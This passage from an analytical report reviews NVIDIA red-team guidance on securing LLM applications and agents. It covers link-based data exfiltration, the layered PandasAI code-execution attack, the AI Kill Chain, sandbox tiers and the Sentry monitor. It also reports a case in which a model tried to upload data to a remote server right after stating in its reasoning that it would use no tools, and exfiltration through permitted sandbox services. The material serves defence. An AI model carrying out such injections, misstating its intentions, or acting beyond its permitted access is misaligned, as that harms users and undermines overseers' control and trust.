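Harang advises that the interface should not load or open such content without the user's involvement, or should at least do so only for safe sites, and should always show where a link goes. Lynch and Harang went further in 2025 and recommended removing every link from the model's output. The application can still link to sources, as advised earlier, by adding its own links to the documents it retrieved. Lynch and Harang accordingly allow links from static sources.

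### Tools that could face the internet

WWT's *Black Hat 2024 Recap* (2024), an attendee's account, lists tool flaws as the most serious of the talk's three categories, ahead of indirect prompt injection and badly drawn trust boundaries. Harang applies his rule about building for the open internet to tools in particular. The LangChain components broke that rule by accepting whatever the model wrote.

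NVIDIA's 2023 best-practices post describes how a stricter email tool could work. The model can supply a message number, choose "reply" or "forward" from a fixed list, and write the body text. The tool removes any HTML from that text and can refuse to forward a message to anyone outside the user's address book. It holds its own authorisation, which is never passed to the model. Before a sensitive action, it shows the user a summary and asks for confirmation. In a TechTarget interview, *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang added that the tool's output also needs checking, because otherwise it can carry an attacker's text into the next model call.

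The remaining permissions should follow least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. For example, a tool that looks up delivery dates needs only read access to one table.

These measures limit what an attacker can do, but they don't make the model's choices trustworthy. If the model chose the wrong number, the strict email tool would still forward the wrong message to a real contact, which is why the confirmation step matters.

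### When the tool runs code

Fixed parameters don't help much when a tool's purpose is to run whatever code the model writes. Harang's example was an application for analysing a table of data. It first used a model to check that the user's question was on topic. A model then turned the question into Python code, which ran in an environment that allowed only part of the language, and the application returned charts and text.

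Kai Greshake of the red team got through every stage with one message built in layers. The outer layer got past the topic filter. The next two steered how the application prepared the question and wrote the code, so that the model reproduced the attacker's code. That code escaped the restricted environment and ran a command on the host machine. The environment was meant to keep code away from the operating system but left an indirect route open. The application also showed users its intermediate results, including the filter's, which would help an attacker adjust each layer.

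Lynch and Harang's 2025 slides show an attack with the same five layers under CVE-2024-12366, a flaw in PandasAI, an open-source library that generates code to answer questions about data. This is probably the case Harang presented in 2024 without naming the product. NVIDIA had reported problems to the PandasAI maintainers six weeks earlier, and disclosure was still under way at the time of the talk.

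NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) explains why filtering the generated code failed. PandasAI tried to block dangerous operations, but generated code could reach untrusted libraries through the trusted ones that had imported them. The maintainers released a fix in July 2024 for the attack NVIDIA had reported, but in November NVIDIA sent them another that still worked. The CVE entry followed in February 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) credited Harang and four colleagues with the report. PandasAI now offers stricter settings and an optional sandbox.

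Harang's immediate remedy in the 2024 case was to block the application's release. The lasting remedy is to run the code in a hardened, short-lived sandbox. He imagined telling the attacker, "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." The sandbox protects the rest of the system, but an analysis tool has to be able to read the data it analyses, so only cutting off the network stops an attacker from sending that data out.

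### What the red team still found in 2025

In October 2025 NVIDIA published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which Harang co-wrote. All three of its main findings had appeared in the 2024 talk.

| Finding in October 2025 | Counterpart in the 2024 talk | Remedies in the 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Applications run generated code without enough isolation | The data-analysis application | Match the model's reply to a fixed set of permitted functions; sandbox any code that must run |
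| RAG stores have weak controls on reading and writing | Exposed files and poisoned documents | Review how permissions pass from the source to the store; keep tightly controlled document sets for subjects such as HR |
| Interfaces display active links and images | Session data leaving through a link | Load images only from approved sites; show the full address or make links inactive |

Logging and revealing refusals are missing from the top three, but without counts from either year, it is unclear whether they became rarer. The persistence of the other three also doesn't show that the remedies fail. The red team says it assesses systems before they reach production, so it keeps seeing new applications whose developers may be making these mistakes for the first time. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* again listed code execution and weak access control, this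 time in agents, along with unrestricted outbound connections and exposed credentials.

### The cost of restricting retrieval

An obvious objection to these measures is that people want RAG because it can search everything. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that one of their own suggested defences, strict control over what enters the store, leaves the model with less to draw on. They add that checking where each document came from would require some authority to sign documents, and it isn't clear who that would be.

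NVIDIA concedes much of this in the 2025 post. Summarising a day's email is a valuable feature, but it requires letting strangers write to the store. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude external email or search it separately, and choose whether to search their own documents, their organisation's or everything. These options keep the assistant more useful than a ban would, but they rely on users choosing well. A search limited to the organisation also still includes documents from a dishonest colleague or a hijacked account. Neither NVIDIA nor Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much such restrictions reduce the assistant's usefulness.

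Many tasks seem to lose little functionality when they are secured. An application can summarise external email in a model call that has no tools and no access to other files, and display the result without links. A hostile email could then distort the summary but could not be used to steal data. Lynch and Harang accept that risk of misinformation and suggest reducing it with citations and user education. Questions such as whether a supplier's offer fits a confidential budget are harder to handle safely, because the model needs the supplier's text and the private figures in the same prompt. The developer can still remove links and tools from that answer, but the user then has to send the reply to the supplier personally.

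## Securing agents that choose their own actions

An agent could itself send that reply to the supplier, and it might look at the supplier's website first without anyone telling it to. When a model chooses its own steps, the developer can't know in advance what it will read before it acts. Harang and Becca Lynch, a colleague on NVIDIA's red team, discussed this problem in their 2025 Black Hat talk.

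### Four levels of autonomy

In NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, published in February 2025, Lynch and Harang ranked applications by how much control the model has over what happens next.

| Level | What follows a user's request | Main controls NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | Ordinary security for web services |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | Order the steps so that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool |
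| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points, with no loops | List the paths, then isolate or clean the untrusted data on the risky ones |
| 3 | The model calls tools freely, revises its plan and decides when to stop | Clean untrusted data on arrival, track where it goes, and consider manual approval of sensitive actions |

Counting the possible paths shows why loops matter. A Level 1 application has one path. A Level 2 application with three decision points and two options at each has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a developer can check them all. Now take a Level 3 agent with four tools: a web reader, an email sender, a calculator and a clock. If it can use any of them at each step, there are 4ⁿ possible sequences of n calls. The dangerous sequences are those in which it reads a web page and later sends an email, because by then an attacker may be choosing the words or the recipient.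 Their number is:

4ⁿ − 3ⁿ − n × 3ⁿ⁻¹

The second term removes the sequences with no web page, and the third removes those with no email after the first web page. With three calls, 10 of the 64 sequences are dangerous, and with ten calls, about 793,000 of the 1.05 million are.

Tainted data is data that an attacker may have influenced, including any model output derived from it. Taint tracing means marking a run of the application once such data enters, then blocking sensitive tools or asking the user to authorise them again. NVIDIA recommends this at Level 3, even though it calls it "almost intractable" in general at that level. Both can be true because nobody can predict where the taint will spread, but software can easily set a flag when the agent opens a web page. The flag is crude, because it makes everything the agent does afterwards count as suspect, including a harmless email to a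 colleague.

NVIDIA found in its early work on agents that the risk comes mostly from the tools, so a higher level does not by itself mean more risk. A Level 3 agent that can only write text may mislead its user, while a Level 1 application that feeds web pages into a payment tool could lose money. The AI company Hugging Face has a similar scale that combines tool use and complexity in one rating. NVIDIA assesses them separately, which makes the analysis longer but lets the developer see whether to change the tools or the flow of data.

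### Untrusted input, a model and a tool

Lynch and Harang reduced the attacks in their talk to one pattern, which they called the universal antipattern. A system takes in untrusted input, parses or alters it using something an attacker can manipulate, such as an LLM, and passes the result to a tool. The LangChain and PandasAI flaws both follow this pattern.

They drew three principles from it. The first is to assume prompt injection, a play on the security maxim "assume breach". The second is "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it", which covers passwords and private files as well as tools. The third is "Once tainted, always untrusted", so a model's summary of a hostile document is still untrusted.

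Their demonstrations with coding agents began with hostile text or software planted in a public code project. A user then asked an agent to do an ordinary job there, such as resolving open issues or testing a proposed change. The agent came across the planted material and ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. One slide shows an agent failing to install a test package because the name was slightly wrong, then working out the right name and trying again. The persistence that makes a Level 3 agent useful would have kept an attack going where a simpler program would have stopped at the first error.

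### The AI Kill Chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, breaks an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a place to stop it. Its worked example is a RAG application that draws on private documents and collects comments from a public developer forum. NVIDIA's author page for Rich Harang lists both this post and the sandboxing guidance discussed below.

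| Stage | What the attacker does | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Reads the documentation and probes the application, learning that it collects forum comments | Limit access, remove detail from error messages and watch for probing |
| Poison | Posts a comment containing hidden instructions | Clean public sources before they enter the store |
| Hijack | Waits for another user to ask about the topic, so that the model reads the comment and encodes private documents in a web address | Process forum comments and private documents in separate model calls |
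| Persist | Does nothing, since the comment stays in the store and works again | Record which sources each answer used, then find and delete the comment |
| Impact | Receives the documents when the user's browser requests the address | Remove addresses from the output and restrict which sites the page can contact |

The framework also has an iterate/pivot loop, which this example does not reach because the application is only Level 1. In an agent that loops, an attacker can replace the agent's goals, poison further data sources, or have the agent collect new instructions on every pass. NVIDIA's defences include giving the agent fewer tools, checking its plan against the user's original request, and requiring human approval when it tries to expand its task.

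Some links in the chain are harder to break than others. Cleaning the comments depends on recognising hostile text, which an attacker can reword. Removing addresses blocks one way for data to leave but leaves any others open. Separate model calls are more reliable because they protect the private documents whatever the comment contains, but they are also the hardest to arrange in an agent that must combine information from many places.

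### What a sandbox has to block

Coding agents are awkward to secure because their purpose is to run code, and they do so with the user's own permissions. NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, therefore focuses on what that code should be able to reach, and makes three controls mandatory.

The sandbox must block network connections except to approved places. Otherwise an attacker can send files out or take remote control of the machine. It must also block the agent from writing files outside its workspace, the folder for the current project. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for instance when the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit one of them can run code outside the sandbox.

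The third control protects configuration files, even those inside the workspace. These files can contain commands that the coding tool runs outside the sandbox, or standing instructions that shape what the agent does later. Under the guidance, a user cannot approve an agent's change to such a file and has to edit it by hand.

The operating system should enforce these limits because the coding application can't monitor everything that an agent's commands set off. If the application allows the agent to run a project's tests, it can inspect that command, but the tests may start another program that it can't monitor. An operating system control covers every process in the sandbox, however it started. PandasAI's filter had a similar limitation to the coding application's.

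Many sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they protect, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code out. The guidance therefore recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel, which slows things down a little, though often by less than the model calls do. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace and running the whole code editor, along with everything it launches, in the sandbox. The agent should get only the credentials for its current task, preferably short-lived ones that it never handles directly. The guidance also recommends rebuilding the sandbox regularly, perhaps weekly for a virtual machine, so that old secrets and code don't pile up.

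NVIDIA arranges permissions in four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to certain critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files.
3. The company allows specific outside operations that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular action.

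### When people stop reading the requests

The most common safeguard is to ask the user before each action, but people who have approved dozens of harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them. The tiers are meant to prevent this approval fatigue by allowing routine actions without approval and forbidding the worst ones outright, so that requests are rare enough for people to take seriously.

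The guidance rules out reusing past approvals, because a user who approved a legitimate change to a sensitive file would also be approving whatever an attacker later writes there. This is sound security, but it brings back some of the interruptions, and NVIDIA gives no figures for how many requests remain or how carefully people read them. If the tier-two and tier-three rules fit the work badly, users will again spend the day approving requests.

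Even a user who pays attention may be misled. In one of the 2025 demonstrations, the planted text instructed the agent to make up an excuse for the command the attacker wanted the user to approve. By the third principle, the agent's explanation is tainted too. An approval screen should therefore show the actual command and its destination, taken from the software that will carry it out.

The guidance also leaves out a large risk, inaccurate or maliciously altered output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A coding agent can obey every rule of the sandbox and still write a security hole into the project, because it has permission to write there. The damage comes when the company ships the code. Code review is the natural remedy, but someone who used an agent to save time may lack the time or knowledge to review what it wrote. The exclusion is reasonable for a document about sandboxes,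 but a company that adopted only this guidance would still need tests and code review that the agent can't alter.

### The agents NVIDIA tested in 2026

In July 2026, NVIDIA's red team reported on six months of testing agents, from coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The findings are the team's rather than Harang's own. The exploitable agents usually had the same four weaknesses: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound connections, and readable secrets.

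Missing access control was the most common problem. NVIDIA found several agents that held one person's credentials and answered anyone on the internal network. A colleague could use that person's access just by chatting with the agent, and could often extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. This is an old mistake, and no advance in resisting prompt injection would fix it, because an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would still serve the wrong person.

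In the assessment, agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Strict network limits forced the team to work entirely through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. But the team could often still get secrets this way, because the agent could read them and repeat them in the chat, an approved channel that the network limits didn't block.

NVIDIA ranks its recommendations roughly by importance. Access control comes first, followed by using a hardened sandbox, blocking network connections by default, keeping secrets where the agent can't reach them, installing software only from vetted sources, and limiting tools and storage to what the job needs. Using a recent frontier model is last. NVIDIA says these models are harder to manipulate, but that someone with enough time and expertise can still manipulate nearly all of them. It also found that safety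 instructions in the prompt and second models acting as judges routinely failed.

That ordering fits Harang's argument, but the assessment doesn't include success rates or the number of agents tested. It can't show how much a better model would have helped. The testers were also specialists with time to spare, so "nearly all" describes what a capable attacker can do, and many attackers will be less capable or patient.

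### Removing tools, and a request that went nowhere

The simplest way to limit an agent is to take tools away, which Harang wrote about in a late 2026 post. The July assessment likewise advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. A command-line tool can do almost any job, which makes it useful to both developers and attackers. Replacing it with one tool that runs a single project's tests and another that searches its files takes more work, and each new kind of task may need another tool.

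Harang also posted about a case in which a sandbox stopped an unexpected request. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, the model tried to send a file to remote storage in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

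According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model was asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. It looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed and read the network settings, then tried to upload a short placeholder string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The sandbox had no route to the internet, so no data left it. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, and got a normal answer when it ran the same prompt again.

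The case is poor evidence of espionage, because Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate and outside researchers thought a quirk of training more likely. Cohere also sells private installations of its own models and competes with Alibaba; the headline of AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) calls Cohere a rival. Alibaba had not commented when that report appeared.

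The incident is better evidence for network limits. Nobody has identified an attacker or an injected instruction, and the block worked without anyone needing to know why the model made the request. Anyone relying on the model's stated reasoning would not have expected the attempt. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a company making a million similar calls would see about ten such attempts.

### OpenShell and Sentry

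Harang also posted a link to NVIDIA's response to these problems, a platform combining a software sandbox called OpenShell with a monitor called Sentry that runs on separate hardware. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 28 September in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, after several AI laboratories had reported agents breaking out of test environments.

OpenShell is open source and applies much of the January guidance. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to limit blast radius* (2026), the agent can open only the files a policy lists, and can connect only when the policy allows both the destination and the program making the connection. The agent runs without administrator rights. OpenShell can also route model calls through a service that supplies the credentials, so the agent doesn't need to hold them.

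Sentry is designed for cases where an agent, or an attacker controlling it, defeats the software on its own machine. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes it as running on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry can inspect the agent's messages, examine the memory of the environment the agent runs in, and cut the agent off, without relying on anything the host computer reports. NVIDIA says this can happen within milliseconds.

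NVIDIA has a commercial interest here. Sentry requires BlueField-4 hardware, and the full design runs agents on NVIDIA's Vera processors, so the company is selling a remedy for a risk that its own staff publicise. Still, putting a monitor where the monitored program can't reach it is sound engineering. *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security* (Alspach, 2026) reports that an executive at the security firm GuidePoint welcomed the design, although many businesses may not benefit immediately.

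The more serious limit is that the policy itself may permit data to leave. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lasso got private data out of OpenShell through services the policy allowed, without breaking any of its rules. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* acknowledges that a policy can be wrong and that an approved service can still move data.

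Sentry might detect some of these transfers because it also uses AI models to classify an agent's traffic, but those models can make mistakes too. NVIDIA's August post sensibly proposes that a risk score may take permissions away from an agent but must never grant any. If the classifier is fooled, the agent then keeps only the access it already had, and a false alarm causes only an interruption.

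### What the restrictions cost

*NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, Expert Insights' report on the 2025 talk, includes advice to avoid live internet sources and to collect and clean outside data centrally. An agent built for web research would lose most of its usefulness under these restrictions. The talk's slides also recommend minimising autonomy wherever possible.

How much this reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. The July assessment describes a "digital coworker" that reads a bug report, writes and tests a fix, and submits it for human review. A stranger may have written the report, so the whole run is tainted. The agent can still do nearly all the work in a sandbox with no internet connection, using vetted packages, and a person can approve the submission. The company loses little, because it would probably have wanted that review anyway.

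An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email loses much more, because it can only draft replies if a person has to approve each one. The developer could instead fix the recipient, enforce a maximum price with ordinary software, and have the model choose only from prepared offers. That agent could run unattended, and an attacker who took it over could at worst obtain an offer the company had already judged acceptable. But it would negotiate less well, because it couldn't propose an unusual deal that suited both sides.
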